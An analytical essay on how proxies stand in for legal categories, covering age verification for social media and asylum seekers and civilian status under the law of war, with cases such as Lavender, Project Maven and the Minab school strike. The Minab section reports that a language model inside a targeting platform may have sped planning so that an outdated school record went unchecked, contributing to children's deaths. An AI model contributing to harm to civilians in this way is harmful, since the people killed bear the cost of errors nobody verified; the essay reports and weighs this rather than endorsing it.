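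In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide at least some of the cases by mid-year. In late May the commissioner told the Senate that she had not reached a final view. A government bill in June would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). By October, eSafety's guidance listed a maximum fine of A$109.2 million (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

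That month, Bloomberg reported that the government planned legal action against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). The communications minister said the commissioner was using her powers "to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026).

The law is also being challenged in court. On 3 November the High Court began a two-day hearing of cases brought by Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both argue that the ban burdens political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. Reddit also argues that the law raises privacy problems and that its site does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. The government says the ban protects children from harm.

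### Britain's "highly effective" standard

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that carry pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. In its January 2025 guidance, Ofcom lists seven methods it considers capable of this: open banking (a bank confirms its customer is an adult), photo identification, face estimation, mobile operator checks, credit cards, digital identity services and estimates based on an email address. It rules out self-declaration, which seems to account for half of the Australian problem.

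A method on the list must also meet four criteria in use. It must be technically accurate, which means it performs well in tests, and robust, which means it copes with real conditions, including attempts to fool it. It must also be reliable, giving consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and fair, working not much worse for some groups, such as particular ethnicities, than for others. Ofcom set no numerical pass mark for any of these criteria, which leaves room for better technology but means a company cannot know in advance that its system is good enough.

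*Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* (Burt, 2026) reports that Ofcom is investigating whether the device-level checks on Pornhub, which Aylo owns, meet that standard. Checking age once on a device gives adults more privacy because they don't have to hand documents to every site they visit. But the result is tied to the device, so a child using an older sister's tablet gets her result.

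Aylo complains that uneven enforcement is driving users to sites that ignore the law, as Burt (2026) reports in *Uneven age check enforcement has warped UK’s online adult content market*. Aylo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is fair. A site could identify every minor correctly and still leave children's exposure unchanged if the minors it turned away went to sites with no age checks.

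### Asylum seekers without papers

Shops and websites can send doubtful cases to a stronger check. There is often no stronger check for asylum seekers who say they are children, because they have no documents or the authorities don't trust the ones they have. A child mistaken for an adult may have to share a room with adult strangers, without a school place or a social worker, while an adult mistaken for a child may live and study among children. Raising the challenge age makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

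In Britain, officials usually judge age by sight first. They may treat someone as an adult if two of them conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. Social workers make the fuller assessments. Since a 2003 court ruling against the London borough of Merton, they have had to look beyond appearance in all but obvious cases and ask about the person's family, schooling and journey. The interview shows whether the person's account is coherent and how old they seem to the people present. Trauma, poor interpreting or unrecorded birthdays can make an honest account look false. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that whether someone is a child is a question of fact with a right or wrong answer, and that judges can decide it for themselves. However, they have to work from much the same evidence.

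X-rays and scans show how far bones or teeth have developed, but healthy people reach the same stage years apart. In 2017, Sweden used wisdom-tooth X-rays and magnetic resonance scans of the knee to assess the ages of nearly 10,000 asylum seekers. In *Error Rates for Unvalidated Medical Age Assessment Procedures*, Mostad and Tamsen (2019) estimated that about 15% of the males were children, and that the procedure classified about 33% of those children as adults and 7% of the adults as children.

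Out of 1,000 people, that would mean about 50 children classified as adults and 60 adults classified as children. The procedure classified 93% of adults correctly, but adults so outnumbered children that they would still make up more than a third of those classified as children. These estimates depend on a statistical model, since nobody knew the true ages. Age may be the most factual of the four categories, but researchers usually cannot look it up for this group.

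In July 2025 the British government announced that it would test facial age estimation for disputed cases. The method is quicker than an interview, involves no radiation and might well be more consistent than an official's first impression. But some algorithms in NIST's tests made their worst errors on people born in Africa, where many asylum seekers come from, and a hard journey may change a face in ways that ordinary training photographs do not cover. An estimate near 18 should be treated as inconclusive unless a stronger check supports it.

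### Age as a proxy for maturity

Legislators use age mostly because young people are, on average, less able to weigh risks, easier to pressure and more dependent on others. Age is a proxy for these traits, and an age check is in turn a proxy for age.

Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries for *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019). Reasoning reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint and related traits kept developing past 18. The right age limit may therefore depend on whether a decision requires calm thought or resisting temptation around other people.

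The case for a fixed age limit is that everyone can know it in advance and that it treats people of the same age alike. Nobody has to convince an official that they are mature, so the official's prejudices have less influence. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The majority conceded that some younger people are more mature than some adults, but feared that a jury judging each defendant separately might let the brutality of a crime outweigh the offender's youth.

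But a fixed age limit treats people differently when nothing important about them has changed. Noah Jones was 15 when he joined the Digital Freedom Project's case as a plaintiff, but by the time of the hearing he was 16 and the ban no longer applied to him. An asylum seeker who turns 18 does not become less vulnerable overnight. English law already makes exceptions in medicine. Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, a child under 16 has been able to consent to treatment if they understand it well enough.

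A doctor who knows the patient and can explain the treatment has a reasonable chance of judging the patient's maturity, but a platform with millions of users does not. Any maturity score it produced would be harder to check or contest than a birth date, so a fixed age limit is better for mass screening. Behavioural systems could still make that limit less clear, because a model that detects childlike use may also flag adults who are lonely, inexperienced or disabled. Some of them might benefit from more protection, but a company that gave it to them on these grounds would be restricting adults for their apparent vulnerability while telling them it was checking their age.

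## Civilian: what the law of war asks and what a sensor can see

Unlike age, which depends on a date of birth even when no record can be found, civilian status does not depend on any single fact. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, defines civilians by exclusion, as everyone who belongs to neither the armed forces nor a levée en masse (a population that spontaneously takes up arms against an approaching invader). For civil wars, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also defines civilians by exclusion, leaving out members of the state's forces and of organised armed groups.

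This definition is hard for a classifier to apply because civilians share no feature that fighters lack. A camera system can only look for signs that someone is a fighter and treat everyone else as a civilian. Its mistakes therefore depend on which signs it looks for and how many it requires.

### Gaining and losing protection

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to aim attacks only at military targets. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". They regain this protection when they stop, although a court may still try them for what they did.

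Distinction allows some attacks that will kill civilians. A commander may bomb an arms depot knowing that civilians live next door, if the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions to reduce it. Misclassifying a civilian can therefore lead an attacker to target that person directly or to leave them out of the estimate of civilian deaths.

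Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if they are unsure. Article 52 similarly requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, house or place of worship, is not being used for military action. A camera may correctly identify a school without resolving that doubt, because the doubt is about how the school is being used, for example whether someone has put a mortar in the playground.

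Enemy soldiers also gain protection once they are out of the fight. Under Article 41, nobody may attack a person who is in the enemy's hands, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule covers anyone whose condition an attacker should recognise, so an attacker who fails to notice may still violate it.

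Surrender is the easier case for a machine, since the person surrendering has to make their intention clear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) lists the accepted signals. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands or a white flag, aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise these signals, and some autonomous platforms already do.

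Incapacity has no agreed signal. A soldier lying still may be unconscious or taking cover, and a badly wounded one who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Wood argues that an attacker's duty depends on what they can reasonably know, so infantry clearing a trench must notice wounds that a pilot overhead could not. This standard is fair to pilots but more troubling as a rule for designers, because a weapon with a worse camera would be expected to recognise fewer wounded people. The duty to take precautions partly addresses this problem. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, hold that an attacker must use any sensor that would improve identification, if doing so is militarily feasible.

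### How much doubt is too much

Countries disagree about how strong the presumption of civilian status is. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and its Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual asserted that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The department worried that a presumption would put civilians at greater risk, probably because fighters would gain more by dressing like them. In July 2023 it reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets.

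Under the Protocol, a person must be treated as a civilian if doubt remains, whereas the American presumption is only the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement, and contrary information can displace it. A military lawyer writing in Articles of War complained that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that nobody could tell a commander what degree of certainty would overcome the presumption. The complaint applies equally to the Protocol, which gives no figure either. Britain declared on ratifying the Protocol that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains. Schmitt and Thurnher read the rule as barring an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

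A manual also needs people to apply it. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's center for protecting civilians has cut most of its staff.

A machine can hold fire because of doubt only if someone sets a numerical limit. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that software could assign values to what its sensors register. A small body, which may be a child's, would lower the probability that the person is a fighter, and a weapon would raise it. The system would hold fire when doubt exceeded a set level. Commanders could adjust that level before launch, accepting more doubt on a battlefield with heavy fighting than in a quiet district.

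There are two possible reasons for accepting more doubt in heavy fighting. The first is that hesitating may get soldiers killed. An unmanned system has no life to lose, and Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it could wait until someone fires at it. The second is the value of the target and the chance of finding it again, which applies equally to machines and soldiers. A threshold copied from human practice would therefore be too permissive for a machine wherever danger to the soldier justified it.

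### Uniforms and openly carried arms

Uniforms make a legal fact, membership of an army, visible from a distance. The older Hague and Geneva rules extended this idea to militias. To qualify as prisoners of war after capture, militia members had to have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign "recognizable at a distance", carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war. The sign and the openly carried weapon are proxies created by law to show an enemy whom to shoot at. Proposals for machine-readable emblems follow the same reasoning.

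Even a perfect uniform detector would get some people's legal status wrong. Military medics and chaplains often wear uniform, but the law protects them. A soldier on weekend leave in jeans is not a civilian, because membership in the armed forces ends only when the soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life. But where both armies dress as the rules require, these cases are exceptions, and Wood is right that machines can match clothing to a known uniform.

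A fighter who wears no uniform is a harder problem. The ICRC argues that such fighters lose the privileges of a prisoner of war but do not become civilians, because otherwise an armed force could gain protection by breaking the rules. The Protocol allows for irregular fighters who cannot distinguish themselves by dress, but they must at least carry their arms openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them preparing for it. A rifle may then be the only visible sign of a fighter, and it is a poor one where civilians also need weapons to protect themselves, which Wood says is common in failed states and civil conflicts.

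The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) proposes that, in non-international armed conflicts, an organised armed group consists only of people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities. People with this "continuous combat function" lose protection from attack for as long as they keep it, including while they sleep. A farmer who joins an occasional ambush remains a civilian and loses protection only for the duration of each act. If a member of the group and the farmer are asleep in the same room, an enemy may attack the member but not the farmer, and no image of the room could show which is which. Evidence of a continuous function has to come from what a person has done over weeks or months.

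### Three tests and a man digging

No treaty defines direct participation, so the ICRC's guidance sets out three tests, and an act must meet all three. Suppose a drone's thermal camera shows a man digging beside a road at two in the morning.

The first test, the threshold of harm, requires that the act be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects. The camera can detect a warm body, digging and perhaps an object going into the hole, but not what is inside the object. Whether harm is likely also depends on who will use the road. An analyst therefore has to predict harm from images that could show a man burying a bomb in the path of a patrol or a farmer whose turn for irrigation water comes at night.

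Direct causation requires that the act itself cause the harm, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. In its commentary, the ICRC interprets "direct" as a single causal step, so planting a bomb counts, while assembling one in a workshop generally doesn't. A sensor that follows people and vehicles for days might link the man to a workshop and to the person who later detonates the bomb. But if he only digs the hole and someone else brings the bomb the next day, his status depends on whether the digging was part of an agreed plan. The video would look the same if he had dug a drain and a bomber had later used it.

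The last test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict and harm another. A man who mines a road to extort money from lorry drivers is committing a serious crime but may not be taking part in the war. The ICRC looks at the purpose built into the operation rather than his private motives, but even that purpose is not visible in the hole he digs for the mine. An intercepted phone call might reveal it, if the analyst knows who is speaking and understands the slang.

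The ICRC counts specific preparations, the journey to the place and the journey back as parts of an act of direct participation in hostilities, so a man who has planted a bomb may still be a lawful target as he walks home. Once he is back, he regains protection unless he has a continuous combat function. A tracking system that confuses him with another pedestrian on the way home would wrongly treat that pedestrian as a lawful target.

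The first minutes of footage establish none of the three elements, so the presumption protects him. The attacker can keep watching, look for a wire or a second person, or stop the patrol and send someone to inspect the verge. Wood counts laying explosives among the forms of participation that are hard to detect, and says a cautious targeting programme would treat people doing such things as civilians until there was conclusive evidence.

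### Objections from military lawyers

The guidance gives the ICRC's own views and does not bind states. Many military lawyers object to its "revolving door", which lets a man who plants bombs every week become a protected civilian again each time he gets home. In 2006 Israel's High Court took a stricter view of people who join what it called a terrorist organisation and commit a chain of hostile acts. It held that a short rest between those acts is "nothing other than preparation for the next hostility" and does not restore their protection. On that view, the man with the spade could be targeted while eating dinner. That would depend on what he had done before, so a machine would need to recognise him reliably from one week to the next.

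Critics also complain that the guidance favours irregular groups. A cook in a state's army is a lawful target because membership alone is enough, but a cook for an insurgent group stays a civilian because cooking is not a combat function. Critics would prefer membership to be enough on both sides. Their argument is strong on equal treatment, but a state's army has enlistment records and an insurgent group usually does not. Attackers would therefore have to infer membership from a person's associates, relatives or address, and the cook's neighbours might share all of these.

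The angriest dispute is over the ICRC's view that attackers should use no more force than is actually necessary, which could mean capturing a fighter instead of killing him. W. Hays Parks, a veteran Pentagon lawyer, called that part of the guidance "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect" in the title of his reply. As Schmitt and Thurnher summarise the critics' position, a fighter who wants to live can surrender, and the law already protects fighters who surrender.

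### Can a machine make the distinction?

In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argues that machines cannot lawfully choose human targets, mainly because no definition of a civilian exists that an engineer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The Protocol defines civilians by what they are not, and military rules rely on soldiers to interpret them in situations nobody foresaw. Testing can show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification fits the place where the weapon is used.

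Suchman's view of the technology is ten years old, and modern image models learn from examples rather than written rules. That weakens her argument about definitions, but somebody still has to label each training video "participating" or "not participating", and a person looking at footage of the man by the road can't tell which applies either. Investigators could supply reliable labels for the few cases they look into. For the rest, developers would probably have to use what soldiers believed at the time, including their mistakes.

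Schmitt and Thurnher mainly reply that some settings do not require this judgement. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may still be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, or when a warship launches it on the high seas far from shipping routes, as long as limits on area and time keep it away from civilians. They also list what sensors can measure, including an object's shape, speed, material, means of propulsion and radio emissions. All of these help to identify a tank or a missile, but few help to determine whether a man with a spade is a civilian.

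The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suchman sets aside defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an incoming device, and accepts that machines may discriminate well in narrow conditions. The remaining dispute is mostly about targeting people in places where civilians live. She doubts that designers can avoid such places, because the boundaries of combat zones have become fluid.

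Wood argues instead that the law binds attackers, not their equipment. A bomb cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, yet a commander may use one lawfully. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city with five to ten civilians inside, where up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everybody in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may send the drone, and must choose it over the bomb.

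If the only alternative to the drone is the bomb, it is hard to argue for the extra deaths the bomb would cause. But soldiers entering the building might recognise a cleaner, and calling off the attack would spare her. The drone also kills her because it has classified her as a target, whereas the bomb would kill her for being near one. Wood answers that the drone makes no decisions and that the commander's target is the headquarters throughout. Whether that answer works depends on what it means to select a target.

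### Human error as the comparison

Trabucco and Heller object in *Beyond the Ban* that critics of autonomous weapons often compare them with a soldier who identifies targets correctly, when real soldiers frequently make mistakes. They cite research attributing nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war to misidentification by people. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make recognition worse, and experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

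In their main example, American soldiers in Afghanistan fired on a group of women and girls who were cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers knew of earlier attacks in the area and mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the farmers for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass. The shooting killed one and injured four, aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller break the task down into recognising ordinary clothing, noticing that there is no military sign, telling grass-cutting from digging a fighting position, and telling a sickle from a rifle.

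A machine might well have done better on all four, since it would not have been tired or afraid. But it might still have shared the soldiers' expectations, although Trabucco and Heller suppose it would not. Developers can build the same assumption into software by training it on footage in which most people near a past attack are labelled "hostile". Trabucco and Heller also cite a security scanner that identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy as people walk through a doorway. Identifying weapons in a field from the air is much harder, and correctly detecting a rifle does not show who is holding it or why.

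Schmitt and Thurnher add the case of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the instruments. But the climb was a physical measurement, and the crew still had to work out whether the climbing aircraft was civilian.

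Trabucco and Heller leave the matter open. They accept that machines are worse at judgement than at observation, and they call for systematic comparisons of people and machines on particular tasks. They are right to ask for this, but the comparisons should cover more than average error rates, because an exhausted patrol's mistake is limited to that patrol, whereas a software flaw will recur in every drone that runs the software.

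### What it means to select a target

Most official definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this makes selection sound like a single choice, when in military practice a pool of candidates is narrowed in stages. With an autonomous weapon, a person normally chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and describes it in a target profile. The weapon then searches an area for something that matches. A person therefore does part of the selecting even when the system is fully autonomous.

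Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the legal status of the person or object, and identifying the individual target. The duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so an operator who has approved only a category of target cannot fully meet it when switching the weapon on. Proportionality cannot be judged at that point either, because the judgement presupposes a verified military target. If Sari is right, Wood cannot treat the headquarters as the only target once the drone begins choosing among the people inside, and a person or a machine would have to verify anyone it might attack, including the cleaner.

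An operator can do more of the legal assessment in advance for some categories than for others. A tank is a military target by its nature, so an operator who approves the profile "tank" settles most of the legal question for every tank the machine finds. Approving "person digging beside a road at night" settles almost none of it, because people who fit that profile may be doing different things. The ICRC holds that legal assessments may never be delegated to a machine. If both that position and Sari's account of the duty are right, a human has to assess each person the machine finds before the machine may attack.

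## Civilian: proxies used in real targeting

Armed forces used proxies to judge who is a civilian long before they had software to help. The proxies range from a person's sex, which an observer may guess from a silhouette, to a database entry an analyst typed years earlier. Most of what the public knows about them comes from leaks, journalists and occasional official inquiries, and the armed forces concerned dispute much of it.

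### Sex and apparent age

"Military-age male" is American military shorthand for a man or teenage boy who looks old enough to fight. It is a poor proxy for "fighter" because most males of that age are not fighters, even if nearly all fighters are males of that age. If 2,000 of 50,000 such males are fighters, the proxy is wrong about the other 48,000, or 96%.

In February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone spent several hours watching three vehicles drive through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. Analysts watching the video from Florida reported possible children. The crew doubted this, and the report that reached the ground commander described adolescents instead. Someone on the radio said that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, all men, while Afghan elders counted 23, including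 boys aged three and four. A military investigation criticised the drone crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional. The human check worked at first, because the analysts noticed children, but the category of child was loose enough for others to discount what they saw.

The same proxy can distort casualty counts. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2013 the White House denied that it treated every such man near a target as a combatant. If the newspaper was right, men killed by mistake would have been recorded as combatants by default, which would have hidden the errors.

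### Patterns of movement

In a "signature strike", the attacker does not know who the person is and fires because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with militants. The CIA began using such strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and has never published the patterns. In March 2011 a drone strike killed around 40 people at an open-air meeting in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. Residents and Pakistani officials said the meeting was a tribal council settling a dispute over a mine, while American officials said the dead were militants. From the air, a council with armed men present looks much like a meeting of fighters.

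*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the American research organisation CNA, describes a similar problem among American and allied forces in Afghanistan. In 2009 commanders told their forces to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. The forces took more care when striking buildings, but several strikes in 2009 and 2010 still hit groups of people in the open. Civilian harm from air strikes fell after commanders clarified the guidance.

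Commanders justified the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as self-defence against an imminent attack, so it was not formally a signature strike. But as in signature strikes, they inferred who a stranger was from where he went. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla. A drone followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, stopped at a building that analysts linked to Islamic State, and later loaded containers that they thought held explosives. He worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

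The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law of war and blamed the mistake on confirmation bias and poor communication. He also said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike.

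Eight hours of human observation did not correct the error, because the observations were not independent. Once analysts suspected the driver, an ordinary errand looked like preparation for an attack. The original clue was also weak, since white Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul. Lewis and Ilachinski tested their proposals for protective software against the strike and concluded that some might have helped prevent it. One proposal is to alert crews when more people appear near a target, because crews fixated on the target may miss them.

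### Phones and contacts: Lavender

The best-known attempt to score a whole population in this way is Lavender, an Israeli military program. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

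The military has not released the list of features. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives example features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians also move house and change phones in wartime, sometimes because they have no choice.

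Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive unlabelled learning. The software learns what known militants have in common and then searches the rest of the population for the same traits. Nobody has checked whether the rest are militants, so the training data includes no confirmed civilians. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known militants may also have differed from the ones it was looking for.

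Some of the labels used to train Lavender may have been wrong. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A model that learns from the calls of rescue workers labelled as militants will tend to give other rescue workers high ratings.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged about 90% of the selections correct, and the army approved the program's general use. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. Gaza has more than two million civilians, so the program could have made that many mistakes while leaving over 99.8% of civilians unmarked.

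The 3,700 figure is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true number from about 2,400 to 5,000. The error rate also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The people this added had lower ratings, so a larger share of them were presumably not militants.

The definition of "operative" matters even more. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs a government, whereas the legal test is membership of its fighting forces or direct participation in hostilities. According to B., the army sometimes defined "operative" more broadly, and Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Under that definition they would count as correct results, although most would probably be civilians in law. If one in ten of the 33,300 people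 marked "correctly" did such work, the list would include about 7,000 civilians, and the recorded error rate would still be 10%.

Officers then had to check only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, often just listening for a male voice. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. B. said that most mistakes happened because an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who would also pass the check. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a war.

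The 3,700 figure is not an estimate of civilian deaths either, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and often bombed marked men at home with their families. When a man was wrongly marked, everyone killed in the house could be a civilian. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

Some officers defended the system. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about angry soldiers, but people still chose the threshold, and he says they did so while their superiors were shouting for more targets.

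The IDF, Israel's military, rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it said that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

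That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the data science chief described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. However, he was describing a system first used in 2021, and said people make the final decisions. Both sides could be partly right about the human check, since the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tool, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

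### Object detection: the vehicle near Barisha

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Developers trained its algorithms on aerial footage to detect objects such as vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, describes what happened after one detection in Syria in October 2019.

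American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, and most surveillance was focused on it. About 300 metres away, a man called Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

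The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public therefore does not know what the commander believed about the vehicle or how long anyone examined it.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was treating a vehicle near a raid as a threat. This case would still count as a success in a test of how accurately the software finds vehicles. Lewis and Ilachinski propose using the same kind of detection to protect people, for example by warning a crew that an extra vehicle near a building may mean unexpected civilians are present. The software's output would be the same for both uses, and whether the crew fired or waited would depend on whether they took the vehicle as a sign of a threat or of civilians.

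### Stored records: the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The proxy in this case was an old record of the building's use. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. The school had separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Planners still seem to have relied on information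 from before the separation.

The military may have had several chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times, says that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* is more forgiving, arguing that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images. But the warnings and the note, if they existed, would also have given reviewers reason to doubt it.

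American officials have given conflicting accounts. President Trump tried to deny American responsibility, but a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but even if that were true of other schools, it would not have made this one a target. Airwars notes that by June the government had not formally admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

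Outdated information is the best-supported explanation, since officials, satellite images and the preliminary inquiry all support it. There is much less evidence that staffing cuts contributed. Hegseth had cut roles across the department, including at its center for protecting civilians, and the Pentagon was moving to restore up to half of them, according to Raw Story's summary of reporting by The Atlantic, *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026). Fewer staff may well mean fewer checks, but no public finding shows that anyone who left would have corrected this record.

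*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. An AI system could still have contributed without misclassifying anything. The platform condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor, and it processes false records as quickly as true ones. It is not publicly known whether this left people too little time to check the school. Software might also have caught the error, and some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target records with Google Maps.

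The investigating officer sent Central Command the findings in April. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and required further examination. In July, members of Congress were still demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Parts of the story have leaked, but the Pentagon has not publicly established who should have updated the record, why the warnings had no effect, or what Maven displayed to the people who approved the target.

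### Somalia and Afghanistan

Individual disasters cannot show whether a method makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars has tried to look at a longer run of strikes in Somalia, where, according to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017. The figures below compare the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published them, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

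| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

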